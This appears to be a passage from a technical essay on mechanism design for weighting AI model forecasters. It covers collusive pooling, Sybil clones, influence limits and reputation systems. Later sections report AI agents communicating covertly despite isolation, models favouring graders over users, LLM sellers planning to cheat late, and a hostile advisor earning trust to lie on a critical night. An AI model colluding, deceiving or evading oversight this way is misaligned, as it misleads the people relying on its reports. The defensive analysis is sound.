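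WALLA II, the second baseline of Luo and colleagues, applies the same remedy to advisors that choose their own stakes. The copier does worse there because it exactly matches the baseline but is still charged on its stake, so it loses whenever it stakes anything. Under WALLA I, a copier facing rivals at 20% and 80% could stake 0.09 and collect 0.004 on every question, whatever the outcome.

### Allies that agree on one number

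Advisors can also gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose a principal pays each of three experts 1 minus their squared error, and the experts believe that an event has a 40%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, respectively. If they report honestly, they receive 2.38 in total if it happens and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, the average of their beliefs, they receive 2.52 or 1.92, a gain of 0.14 either way. Any joint report between 54.6% and 63.7% also earns them more in total than honest reporting, whether or not the event happens.

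Simon French noticed this in 1985. In 2011 Chun and Shachter named it arbitrage and showed that every strictly proper scoring rule allows it, as do market scoring rules and the weighted-score mechanism. WSU inherits the problem. Suppose the allies hold a total weight P, and let D be the sum of their squared deviations from their own weighted mean, each multiplied by the ally's weight. If they all report that mean:

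1. Their weighted loss falls by D, whatever the outcome.
2. The average loss of all advisors also falls by D, which raises the allies' relative losses and costs them P × D.
3. The difference, multiplied by the step size, is a joint gain in weight of η × (1 − P) × D.

If the three experts each hold a weight of 0.1, then D is 0.014, and at η = 0.1 their joint weight of 0.3 grows by 0.00098 a round. If honest reports would have kept their joint weight steady, pooling raises it from 30% to 50% in about 180 rounds of similar disagreement. Because the weights must add up to one, all of this gain comes from advisors outside the coalition, and a coalition of every advisor would gain nothing.

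An ally has a reason to refuse, though. By its own belief, its relative loss rises by D plus its squared deviation from the pooled forecast, so it expects to lose weight while the group gains. The expert who believes 90% expects to lose about 1% of its weight per round by reporting 60%. Separate vendors would have to compensate one another with money, since they can't transfer weight. Models with a common owner or a common goal need no compensation.

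Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that a third party could also organise the pooling by collecting honest forecasts, passing on the average under each forecaster's name and keeping the difference. They add that forecasting tournaments often have people discuss a question in small groups first, which improves the forecasts but also gives the group a chance to collude.

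If the allies weight their average by their own weights, pooling leaves the day's combined forecast unchanged. But it hides their disagreement, so the manager may think the forecast is more certain than it is. Pooling does more damage over time, because allies that always report the same number have the same losses. Their weights rise and fall together, and the manager can't learn which of them is any good. A poor advisor whose weight would normally fade can keep it indefinitely inside a coalition. WSU's regret bound still holds, but only relative to the forecasts the advisors submitted. The best ally's real beliefs, which the manager never sees, might have been far more accurate.

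Checking for identical forecasts won't catch colluding experts who vary their reports slightly. If the three experts report 58%, 60% and 62%, they keep more than 99% of the gain from colluding.

The pooled baseline doesn't prevent collusion either. Suppose three advisors each stake a third of the pot on whether an event will happen. Two of them can collude, and they believe its probability is 20% and 80%. The third reports 50%. If the colluders report their true beliefs, they jointly lose 3% of the pot whatever the outcome, but they can avoid that loss by both reporting 50%.

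### Contracts that make pooling pointless

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent collusive arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues found one in 2020 that does so when no report is too close to 0% or 100%. With K advisors, let S be the sum of their forecasts minus K/2. Each advisor receives

Sᵏ + k × (r − its own forecast) × Sᵏ⁻¹,

where k is a large even number. The allies' total payment then depends only on the sum of their reports. Within the permitted range, a higher sum earns them more if the event happens and less if it doesn't. They can't gain under both outcomes by changing the sum, and rearranging their forecasts without changing it has no effect.

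The payments make this rule impractical. With five advisors and forecasts between 10% and 90%, k has to be at least 36, and the rule can fine an advisor about a trillion units (the paper's rougher estimate of the largest payment is 10¹³). Scaling the payments down would leave almost no incentive on days when the forecasts average close to 50%. The rule can also pay an advisor that was completely wrong more than one that was completely right.

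Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the restriction on reports. In the units used here, their contract pays each advisor

−(own loss) + (K − 1)² × (loss of the others' average forecast) + β × (probability the others' average gave to what happened),

where β is either negative or at least 2(K − 1)². An advisor's own report affects only the first term, so honesty is strictly best for an advisor acting alone. The allies' total again depends only on the sum of their reports. When β is negative, raising that sum loses them money if the event happens and earns them money if it doesn't. Beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90% have the same sum as three reports of 60%, so pooling gains them nothing.

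A principal can't use these payments directly as weights, because their total isn't fixed. With ten advisors and β just below zero, the total is about zero if all ten were certain and right, and 800 if all ten were certain and wrong. An advisor's own accuracy changes its payment by at most 1, while the others' errors can change it by up to 81. Dividing each payment by the total would give advisors a reason to lie again. A large positive β can also reverse the ranking. With three advisors and β = 8, an advisor that gave 100% probability to the actual outcome receives 5, while two that gave it 50% receive 6 each.

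Freeman and colleagues suggested that also requiring budget balance might lead to an impossibility proof. Lambert and colleagues' 2008 theorem implies that an anonymous and truthful rule that redistributes a fixed pot without allowing arbitrage could not be both normal and sybilproof.

### Lies that everyone expects to pay

A contract can be free of arbitrage and still reward experts for colluding to misreport. In his thesis, Neyman describes a group of experts who are all certain that an event will happen, under the contract with β just below zero. Ten such experts would each expect almost nothing for honest reports, but 80 if all ten reported that the event was impossible. This doesn't count as arbitrage, because they would do worse than honest experts if the event didn't happen, but they are certain that it will.

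Advisors can gain from colluding even when they are unsure of the outcome. If all ten think the event has a 50% chance, honest reports earn each of them about 20, while jointly claiming that the event is certain earns each an average of about 40. The contract pays each advisor more when the others are wrong, so advisors that trust one another can gain by coordinating on inaccurate reports.

Neyman calls this *expected arbitrage*, meaning a joint lie that raises the group's expected total according to at least one member's beliefs and lowers it according to nobody's. He proved that the members can always divide the total so that none expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. Each receives what honest reports would have paid it, plus an equal share of the difference between the group's actual total and the total under honest reports. He left open whether any proper rule is free of expected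 arbitrage.

WSU also allows expected arbitrage, since pooling is a form of it. But when the allies share the same belief, lying lowers their expected joint weight by η × (1 − P) times the weighted sum of the squared distances between their reports and that belief. They can gain only when their beliefs differ, and the gains are moderate. For a principal who fears a bloc of like-minded models, WSU is safer than the arbitrage-free contract.

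In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) proposes random matching as an answer to Neyman's question. After collecting the reports, the principal pairs the experts at random and pays each the difference between its score and its partner's. In a second version, the principal arranges the experts in a random ring and compares each with the one before it. In both versions, colluding experts cannot know in advance whom they will be compared with.

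The proofs don't establish the claim because they cover only allies that draw each other or sit next to each other in the ring, where one ally's gain is another's loss. Allies usually face outsiders as well, and a pooled forecast still helps them there. Averaged over the draw, c allies among K experts keep (K − c)/(K − 1) of the gain from pooling, whatever the outcome, so three allies among ten keep 78%. Random pairs give the same average incentives as the weighted-score mechanism with equal wagers, but add noise. The noise could deter a risk-averse group from colluding, but not if the group plays every day.

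### Asking a coarser question

Freeman and colleagues also studied rules that only require honesty to be at least as good as lying, not strictly better. One of these rules gives every advisor the score of the median report. No coalition can gain under both outcomes by shifting the median, but because every advisor gets the same score, the rule can't separate good advisors from bad ones.

They also proved a result that is more useful for setting weights. An arbitrage-free rule that scores each advisor only on its own report can offer at most two different bets. A third bet between those two would allow arbitrage, because some mixture of advisors on the low and high bets would always earn more if they all moved to the middle one.

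The release manager could use a two-bet loss in WSU. Suppose extra engineers should be on call whenever the risk of failure is above 10%. An advisor that reports more than 10% loses 0.1 if the change works, and one that reports less loses 0.9 if the change fails. An advisor that believes the risk is 12% expects to lose 0.088 by reporting above 10% and 0.108 by reporting below it, so it reports above. Allies that move some of their joint weight from one side to the other gain under one outcome and lose under the other. No switch can raise the group's expected weight by every member's estimate, because members who believe the risk is above 10% want more weight on the high side and those who believe it is below want less. The single copier no longer has a guaranteed profit either, and the weights still add up to one.

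With this loss, an advisor no longer has any reason to distinguish a 12% risk from a 70% risk. WSU's regret bound also applies only if the manager follows one advisor, drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight, because the loss isn't convex. The manager could reward precision again by drawing the threshold uniformly at random between 0% and 100% after the reports are in. But the average loss would then be exactly half the squared error, and copying and pooling would again bring gains on average.

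A two-bet loss therefore suits a manager who has one decision to make and strong reasons to suspect collusion. Otherwise the squared error gives more information, and the manager has to make it hard for the advisors to coordinate.

### Do AI systems coordinate without being told to?

AI agents can collude. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had managed to communicate and worked together on shared projects. According to the same report, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

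These agents' behavior weakens the assumption that reports stay sealed because each model runs in its own environment. It also makes the need for side payments less reassuring, since agents with a common aim don't need to pay one another. But the agents were not making forecasts for weight, so their behavior isn't evidence that models would discover pooling by themselves.

Models might also pool their forecasts without exchanging messages. A model that can predict its allies' forecasts can work out their average, and copies of one model given different evidence may predict each other well. Giving each model evidence that the others can't guess would make this harder.

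The release manager can at least test for pooling that depends on communication. On randomly chosen days, the manager can run each model on its own machine, with no shared storage or network access, and check whether the forecasts differ more than on other days. If a few models disagree much more when isolated, they have probably been pooling their forecasts or reading one another's. The isolated forecasts also show which of them deserves the weight, as long as the models can't tell which days are tests.

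## One advisor posing as many

A vendor that registers one model under several names creates *Sybils*, identities that a single party controls. A coalition of separate advisors has to agree on a plan, and some members may lose by following it, but the vendor avoids both problems. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, point out that Sybils all serve the same interests, unlike colluding parties, whose interests usually differ. A party can also create as many Sybils as it likes, whereas studies of collusion usually fix the number of participants.

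### Splitting a stake gains nothing

In a *sybilproof* mechanism, as Lambert and colleagues define it, an advisor who splits a wager among several names with the same forecast doesn't change anyone else's payment. Since the total payout is fixed, the advisor's combined payment doesn't change either.

The weighted-score mechanism passes this test because it pays each advisor its wager times (1 − its own loss + the average loss). Suppose A splits its wager of 0.5 between two names, staking 0.2 under one and 0.3 under the other, and reports 80% under both. If the change fails, the average loss is still 0.23, so each wager is still multiplied by 1.19. A receives 0.238 under one name and 0.357 under the other, which add up to the 0.595 it would have received under a single name.

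Giving the two names different forecasts doesn't help the party. If its names hold a fraction P of the pot, their combined payment is an amount their forecasts can't change, minus (1 − P) times the sum of each name's wager multiplied by its loss. The party therefore does best when every name reports what the party believes.

Other mechanisms, such as the earlier scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak, reward an advisor for registering under several names. In that scheme, each advisor stakes the same amount and earns the average loss of the others minus its own loss. If one of ten advisors expects to earn D under one name, it can expect 1.8 × D under two names and almost 9 × D under very many. An honest advisor never expects, given its own beliefs, to do worse than the others, so even an inaccurate one has a reason to register again.

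WALLA I, Luo and colleagues' mechanism in which advisors choose their own stakes, also rewards an advisor for posing as many, because its charge grows with the square of each stake. The advisor that was good at judging database changes expected to earn 0.0018 by staking 0.06 against others who staked 0.2. If it posed as ten advisors staking 0.018 each, it would expect to earn 0.0043, and its share of the influence would rise from 23% to 47%.

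### Ninety-seven clones

The Weighted-Score Update (WSU) uses the weighted-score mechanism, so an advisor can't increase the weight it already has by dividing it among several identities. But the usual version of WSU gives every advisor the same starting weight, so a vendor gains by entering one advisor as several before the first round.

Suppose a vendor registers 97 clones of one model alongside three honest advisors, and all 100 names start with a weight of 0.01. On the first night, the honest advisors report a 70% chance of failure and the clones report 5%. The combined forecast is 7%. If the vendor had registered the model only once, the combined forecast would have been 54%.

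To see how long the honest advisors need to recover, let d be the clones' loss minus the honest advisors' loss, and P the honest advisors' total weight. In each round, WSU multiplies every honest weight by 1 + η × (1 − P) × d and every clone's weight by 1 − η × P × d. The ratio of honest weight to clone weight therefore grows by a factor very close to e^(η × d). It starts at 3/97 and has to reach 1, which takes ln(97/3)/(η × d) rounds. At η = 0.05 the results are:

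| Clones | Rounds until the three honest advisors hold half the weight, d = 0.1 | The same, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 695 | 232 |
| 997 | 1,161 | 387 |
| 9,997 | 1,622 | 541 |

At one change a day, 695 rounds take almost two years. Each tenfold increase in clones adds another 460 rounds when d is 0.1.

WSU's regret bound makes the attack look milder than it is, because the damage grows much faster than the bound as names are added. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of names, so going from 4 names to 100 multiplies it by only 1.8. In each round, the clones raise the average loss by (1 − P) × d, and the honest weight grows by η times that amount. The total extra loss before the honest advisors hold all the weight is about ln(1/P)/η, with P at its starting value. If the vendor registers once, P starts at 0.75 and the total is 5.8. With 97 clones, P starts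 at 0.03 and the total is 70, about twelve times as much. Clones that forecast as well as the honest advisors keep their 97% of the weight indefinitely.

Lotteries that give every name the same basic chance are even more vulnerable to clones. Under plain ELF, which awards one prize for a randomly chosen event, 97 clones with a loss 0.3 higher than the honest advisors' would win 96% of the time, however many events the contest covers. The regret bound for FPL-ELF, the truthful method for advisors that plan ahead, grows with the square root of the number of names, so it would be five times as large with 100 names as with 4. In a related result for auctions, Pan and colleagues proved that if a seller must always sell the item, treat bidders alike and make honest bidding optimal, the only sybilproof method is to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, which rules out any lottery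 that a lower bidder can win.

### Coming back under a new name

An advisor can also use its names one after another. Suppose the release manager gives every newcomer a weight of 0.1 and scales the others down to make room. A vendor whose model falls below 0.1 can withdraw it and register it again under a new name, so the most it can lose through bad forecasts is the weight it holds above 0.1.

This gives even a myopic advisor a reason to misreport under WSU. Suppose an advisor with a weight of 0.1 believes that today's change has a 5% chance of failing, and everyone else reports 5%. If it also reports 5%, its weight stays at 0.1. If it reports 100% and the change fails, its weight rises to 0.108 at η = 0.1. If the change works, its weight falls to 0.091, but it can return under a new name with a weight of 0.1. It therefore does best by reporting 100%.

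Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how far this problem can be avoided. In their model, players are paired at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating. Everyone can see the full history of every name. Players who can't change names can keep everyone cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period, but if names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by taking a new one.

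Players can still sustain cooperation by agreeing that everyone will cheat forever after the first offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player ends cooperation for everyone. A more robust convention is to treat newcomers badly until they have built up a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one.

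For the release manager, "paying dues" means that new advisors start with very little weight, which also slows down good newcomers. At η = 0.05, a new model whose loss is 0.1 lower than everyone else's takes about 440 rounds to reach half the total weight if it starts at 0.1, and about 1,380 rounds if it starts at 0.001. At one change a day, 1,380 rounds take nearly four years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model long before then.

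### Limiting what a new name is worth

The manager can fix the total starting weight of all newcomers instead of the weight of each one. Suppose established advisors share 90% of the starting weight and newcomers share the other 10%, however many there are. If the three honest advisors are established, the 97 clones can cause a total extra loss of only about 2, instead of 70. But an honest newcomer that arrives with the clones shares the 10% with them and starts at about 0.001, so the attacker can keep good new models out by flooding the pool with names.

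*Deposits* avoid this by tying each name's influence to the money deposited under it. Lambert and colleagues describe a version for expert advice in which each forecaster chooses a deposit, which is the most it can lose. Ninety-seven names with €1 deposits then have the same combined influence as one name with a €97 deposit. The principal can add a fixed sum to the pot without losing this property, but a fixed payment to every participant would reward extra names. Lambert and colleagues warn that any scheme in which nobody can lose encourages Sybils, and free starting weight creates the same problem. But deposits let money buy influence, and a hostile vendor would pay if it valued an outage more than the deposit it might lose.

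*Vetting* ties names to real parties. Friedman and Resnick suggest "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an issuer grants each person only once per setting. Cryptography keeps the identifier separate from the person's real name, so people can stay anonymous but cannot shed a bad record. Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which deter repeated registration but exclude participants who expect to gain little.

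The release manager signs contracts with vendors, so vetting them is fairly practical. The manager can assign weight to a model's legal owner, ask which base model each product uses, and let a vendor's new version inherit the old one's weight. Open networks can't do this. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof by Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. The manager may still miss a vendor that sells one model through several apparently unrelated resellers.

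### The influence limiter

If some Sybils get through, the manager can still limit their combined harm. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises a method that Resnick and Sami developed in 2007 and 2008 for sites that recommend films or articles. One such site, Digg, had led to a side market in which people paid to have their articles rated highly.

The principal first chooses n, the largest number of names an attacker might control, and c, the total damage it is willing to accept. Applied to the release manager's forecasts, the *influence limiter* works as follows:

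1. Every name starts with a credit of c/n.
2. The advisors report in turn, and each moves the running forecast toward its own report, but only as far as its credit can cover.
3. Once the outcome is known, the manager adds to each advisor's credit the amount by which its move reduced the loss, or subtracts the amount by which it raised it.

Under squared error, an advisor with a credit of 0.01 can move the forecast 1% of the way toward its report. Squared error is convex and never exceeds 1, so this move can't raise the loss by more than 0.01. Suppose the running forecast is a 5% chance that a change will fail, and the advisor reports 70%, which moves the forecast to 5.65%. If the change fails, the loss falls by 0.0123 and the advisor's credit more than doubles. If the change works, the loss rises by 0.0007.

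Credit never goes below zero, so each name can do at most c/n of net damage, and n names together can do at most c. This holds regardless of how many advisors are honest. An advisor that wants to maximize its influence also does best by reporting honestly.

The attacker can use up much of c in one night, so the manager should choose c based on the worst single night. Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, the established advisors have moved the forecast to 70%, and 97 new clones then report 5%. Each clone moves the forecast 1% of the remaining distance to 5%, so together they lower it to 30%. If c were 0.1, they would lower it only to 64%.

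The limiter also holds back honest newcomers. Suppose that using an honest advisor's forecast in full would reduce the loss by exactly 0.1 every day. The advisor's credit then grows by about 20% a day at first, and if it starts at 0.01, the advisor has full influence after 29 days. If the manager guards against 10,000 names instead of 100, this takes about 54 days. In practice the improvement varies from day to day, which slows the typical newcomer. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest advisor is at most of order log(n/c).

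They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better. An attacker can have its names guess at random, and until a name has a long record, the principal can't reliably tell a lucky guesser from an informed advisor. Any method that limits the damage from n names to c must therefore discard information of order log(n/c) from each honest advisor in the worst case. If the attacker can create unlimited names, the method has to discard all the honest advisors' information.

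The limiter counts only the immediate effect of each report. In a recommender system, a false rating can also distort how the software interprets later honest ratings, a problem Resnick and Sami leave open. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) allows for this delayed damage and bounds the principal's regret relative to a hypothetical algorithm that is told which names are honest. Under its method, an advisor that repeats the running forecast earns nothing because it doesn't change the forecast. But the regret bound assumes that the principal learns the true probability after each event, while the release manager learns only whether the change failed.

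### Pooling records with strangers

The release manager gets one outcome a day, but thousands of other companies may be using the same models. If they all shared their records, they could learn in days instead of years which models deserve trust. But a vendor could invent fake companies to praise its model, so the manager would also have to worry about Sybils among the reviewers.

A simple reputation score can't solve this problem. Prost reports that Cheng and Friedman proved that no *symmetric* reputation function is sybilproof. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on who has rated whom, not on participants' names. An attacker can use its own identities to build a copy of the whole network, ratings included. A symmetric function must give each copy the same score as the original, so one of the attacker's identities ties with the most trusted participant. The weighted-score mechanism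 also treats advisors alike, but it avoids this problem because it uses wagers and outcomes, which an attacker can't copy for free.

Some asymmetric functions are sybilproof because they measure trust from a fixed starting point, such as the companies the manager already knows, and an isolated copy of the network has no link to that point. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements for networks where participants do work for one another, such as file-sharing services.

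*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a system that protects honest users even when most users are malicious. In each round, two randomly chosen users decide whether to interact. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and sees only their own payoff. A film, a restaurant or an AI model can take the place of one user.

The system keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users should interact. Every entry starts at 1, so newcomers begin fully trusted. After each round, a learning algorithm lowers the probability for some pairs and raises it for others. With N users, the total payoff of any group of honest users after T rounds is at most order ρ × ∛(N × T²) below what the group would have earned by dealing only with one another. This holds for every such group at once, so companies with different needs can share one system.

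With k rounds per user, each dishonest user causes the honest group a loss of order ρ × k^(2/3), so the loss per round shrinks as k grows. Christiano also proved that no system can bring the total loss below order ρ × √k, because honest users need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones.

The total still grows with every new name, and honest users do badly when they are rare. In Christiano's main example, a user can give up 1 to do another user a favour worth 1 + ε on average. If a share α of the users is honest, each honest user gains α × ε × k over k rounds per user, minus a penalty of order ρ × k^(2/3)/α. Ignoring constant factors, the gain exceeds the penalty once k is greater than (ρ/ε)³/α⁶. Even if ρ/ε were only 1, that would take 64 rounds per user with half the users honest and 1.4 billion with 3% honest.

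*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) improved on this with a system that behaves optimally after a constant number of interactions per user, even when a large majority of users are malicious.

Several problems remained open in 2014. Honest users have no incentive to follow the protocol. The system handles one interaction at a time and only accepts or rejects proposed ones, so it can't pick the best of a hundred models. It also assumes verifiable identities, but digital signatures are enough for that. They prevent a user from impersonating someone else, but not from inventing new names.

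### Populations of AI agents

AI agents can take new names especially easily. In *Deliberative Curation*, a design for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, Johnson (2026) identifies an agent by its API key, the password a program uses to access a service. Banning an agent has few social consequences, and many agents don't remember being punished, so the system enforces sanctions by blocking access.

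In Johnson's protocol, newcomers have the minimum voting weight and can't review contributions until they have completed a set number of interactions. In a simulation with 100 agents, 82.6% of the contributions that the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a majority vote. With more bad agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks for later work.

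The design looks weak against clones. An agent's reputation rises when it votes with the final decision, so clones that get past the newcomer stage and form a majority would raise one another's reputations by agreeing. The release manager's advisors can't do this because they are scored on the outcome of the change. Every agent also has a minimum weight above zero, so even identities with terrible records have influence if there are enough of them.

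Prost designed MagMell for scientific publishing, where AI has made plausible papers almost free to produce. A new identity has to pay an entry cost, find existing members who will stake some of their own reputation on it, and serve a probation period. Prost argues that identities must have a cost for limits on reputation growth to work.

MagMell also scores each author on several signals and uses the lowest, so an attacker must raise its weakest signal to gain anything. Nobody has implemented the system yet. In simulations on synthetic data, fake identities and floods of generated papers lost rank except when the attack was small. But honest authors' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely, because one weak signal could lower a good author's rank.

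### Separate models that make the same mistakes

Ten models from ten honest vendors may add little more information than ten clones. At the error correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured, even a hundred equally good models provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Kota's three AI judges were equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.5 independent judges. Johnson points out that agents built on the same model aren't independent judges, but the protocol doesn't require them to be diverse.

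Nobody controls all of these models, and each vendor gains by beating the others, so they aren't Sybils. Vetting the owners won't reveal that the models' errors are correlated, and WSU won't correct for it. Suppose nine models have errors that correlate at 0.77, and a tenth is just as accurate but its errors are unrelated to theirs. WSU compares only losses, so each model keeps about a tenth of the weight. Giving the tenth model 44% would minimise the error variance of the combined forecast, making it a third lower than with WSU's weights.

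The principal could fit all the weights together to past outcomes, which accounts for the correlations. But an advisor's weight would then depend on how its report changes the combined forecast, and such a rule can reward exaggeration, as in the case of gradient descent.

A simpler remedy is to give starting weights to families of similar models and divide each family's weight among its members. If the nine similar models share half the weight and the tenth gets the other half, the variance is within 2% of the minimum. This also protects against clones if the manager has placed them in the right family, and the manager doesn't have to prove that one party controls them.

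Questions with a definite answer are a better basis for forming the families than the correlation of forecast errors alone. A surprising outcome makes even good models wrong together, but good models have no reason to pick the same wrong option on a question with a definite answer. The models tested on Colombian law usually did pick the same wrong option. A vendor can hide its clones by making their test answers differ, so this test is better at finding honest models with shared flaws than at finding Sybils.

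## Hostile advisors that earn weight in order to spend it

The release manager can learn who owns a model by vetting it, and how accurate it has been from a long record, but the model could still one day use its weight against the manager. The Weighted-Score Update (WSU) has two main guarantees, a regret bound and truthfulness. Freeman and colleagues proved the regret bound for any sequence of reports and outcomes, so it holds even if a hostile advisor knows every outcome in advance. However, they proved truthfulness only for advisors that want weight. An advisor that wants an outage does best to report honestly, and gain weight under WSU, until the night it plans to cause one.

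### What do AI advisors want?

When honest forecasts score best, a helpful model and a score-seeking model give the same forecasts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. One copy of the model learns from invented articles and memos that the grader rewards one behaviour while the company's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The difference in how the two copies behave shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

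The main subjects were checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader against users and leadership more often as training went on.

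This is partly good news for the release manager. A model that seeks its grader's approval resembles the influence-seeking advisor that truthful mechanisms assume, and the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But the model learned to please a grader in training, and it may not treat the manager's scores the same way. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else, such as later influence. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect its goals. Their measurement can't separate the two, because both behave alike while the grader still matters.

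Language models can plan for the moment when a good record stops being useful. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers in a simulated marketplace where only customer ratings discouraged cheating. When asked about their plans before acting, all the sellers said they intended to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. About 23% intended to exploit "value imbalance", which usually means earning a reputation on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones. The simulation made cheating the most profitable choice, so these figures show what a model will do under such rules, not how often commercial models have such plans.

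### What the regret bound allows

With ten advisors and 1,000 rounds, WSU's regret bound is about 96, so the manager's total loss can exceed the best advisor's by the equivalent of 96 rounds in which the manager was completely wrong and that advisor completely right. This is tolerable if every question matters about equally, but if being completely wrong once keeps the payments system down all night, the bound allows 96 such nights.

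When stakes are equal, a hostile advisor gains little by building up trust. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies two advisors that start with equal weight under multiplicative weights. One is honest and right with probability μ. The other knows every outcome and wants to maximise the principal's loss. If the hostile advisor must fix its whole plan in advance, lying every time is close to the best it can do. Its weight soon shrinks, and the principal's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as if the principal had consulted only the honest advisor.

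*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) shows that a hostile advisor that can adapt does somewhat more damage. It lies until it loses weight, tells the truth until a mistake by the honest advisor restores that weight, and then lies again. If the honest advisor is right with probability μ = 0.9 and each error cuts an advisor's raw weight by a tenth, this cycle raises the long-run loss from 0.100 to about 0.102 per round. No strategy can push the loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here, and an adaptive version of the algorithm removes the hostile advisor's gain in the long run.

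In both papers, every lie does the same kind of damage. An advisor that can choose when to lie could do much better by saving its lie for a high-stakes question.

### Five hundred good forecasts and one lie

Suppose the largest possible loss on a routine change is one unit, and a payments outage with nobody on call causes a loss of 1,000 units. Nine honest advisors report a 5% risk every day. The tenth is hostile, but it knows which changes will fail and reports 100% for those and 0% for the rest. After 500 routine changes, 25 of which fail, its weight under WSU with η = 0.1 has risen from 10% to about 54%. If its loss had been only 0.02 a day lower than the others', its weight would have risen to only about 23%.

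The next change affects the payments system, and it will fail. This time the honest advisors have noticed the danger and report 60%, while the hostile advisor reports 0%. The manager calls in the payments team only if the combined forecast is above 30%. The combined forecast is 28%, so nobody is on call. If the manager instead followed one advisor drawn at random by weight, the expected harm would be the hostile advisor's weight times the stakes, which is 540 units. The hostile advisor's 500 good forecasts saved the manager at most 24 units, because a manager who always forecast 5% would have lost only 24 units in total.

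The lie lowers the hostile advisor's weight only from 54% to 52%. About 18 more days of good forecasts restore it, so the advisor could lie again next month.

Sometimes the hostile advisor doesn't need to report anything different from the others. If the honest advisors have missed the danger and report 5%, it can also report 5%. All ten then have the same loss, and the hostile advisor loses no weight. The manager is no worse off than without it, unless they dropped other checks because of its record.

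A better rule for updating the weights wouldn't solve the problem. If a sound advisor and a hostile one have given identical forecasts for 500 days, any rule that treats advisors alike and uses only their records must give them equal weight on day 501.

### Scaling losses by the stakes

The manager could make important questions count for more by multiplying each loss by what is at stake. If the payments outage counts as 1, a routine change counts as 0.001. The loss remains proper as long as the manager sets the stakes before the advisors report, and the proof of WSU's regret bound still works with the scaled losses:

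scaled regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η × (sum of squared scaled relative losses).

With 500 routine changes and one payments change, the sum is at most 1.0005. At η = 0.5, the largest step size the proof allows, the bound is 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1 disasters, although only one was possible. The 4.6 comes from starting without knowing which advisor is best, and routine questions don't reduce it. The manager would need ten questions at full stakes before the bound ruled anything out, and more than 900 to bring average regret below 0.1.

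Scaling also makes the track record almost useless. Even at η = 0.5, the hostile advisor's 500 perfect forecasts raise its weight only from 10% to 10.1%. An advisor that had predicted certain failure every day would still hold about 8%. The hostile advisor can do much less damage on the important night, but only because the manager is weighting the advisors almost equally again.

Keeping separate weights for routine and high-stakes changes would preserve the routine record, but the high-stakes weights would update very slowly. The manager might therefore let an advisor's routine record count a little towards them. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) tested this kind of borrowing on published results from 14 AI agents that operate phone apps. It estimated an agent's skill at one kind of task by averaging its results on that task and related ones, counting the related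 results at a fraction β of full value.

An attacker with a perfect record on note-taking tasks and no record on phone tasks took over the phone tasks. The shortfall between the chosen agent's true skill and the best agent's rose from 0 to 0.94. Making β smaller didn't help unless it was almost zero, and neither did limiting how many easy results the attacker could collect. If an agent has n note-taking results with an average score of 1 and no phone results, its estimated phone skill is

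(β × n × 1) / (β × n) = 1,

so a single easy success is enough.

The only defence that stopped this attack in Xia and Wang's tests was to borrow no results for an agent that had never attempted the target task. The attacker can get round it by attempting the task once. By their formula, an agent with one failed phone task and 240 perfect note-taking results still gets an estimate of 0.96 at β = 0.1. The release manager could make borrowing safer by averaging in, say, ten imaginary results of ordinary quality. Then β and n would no longer cancel, and a limit on borrowed results would have some effect.

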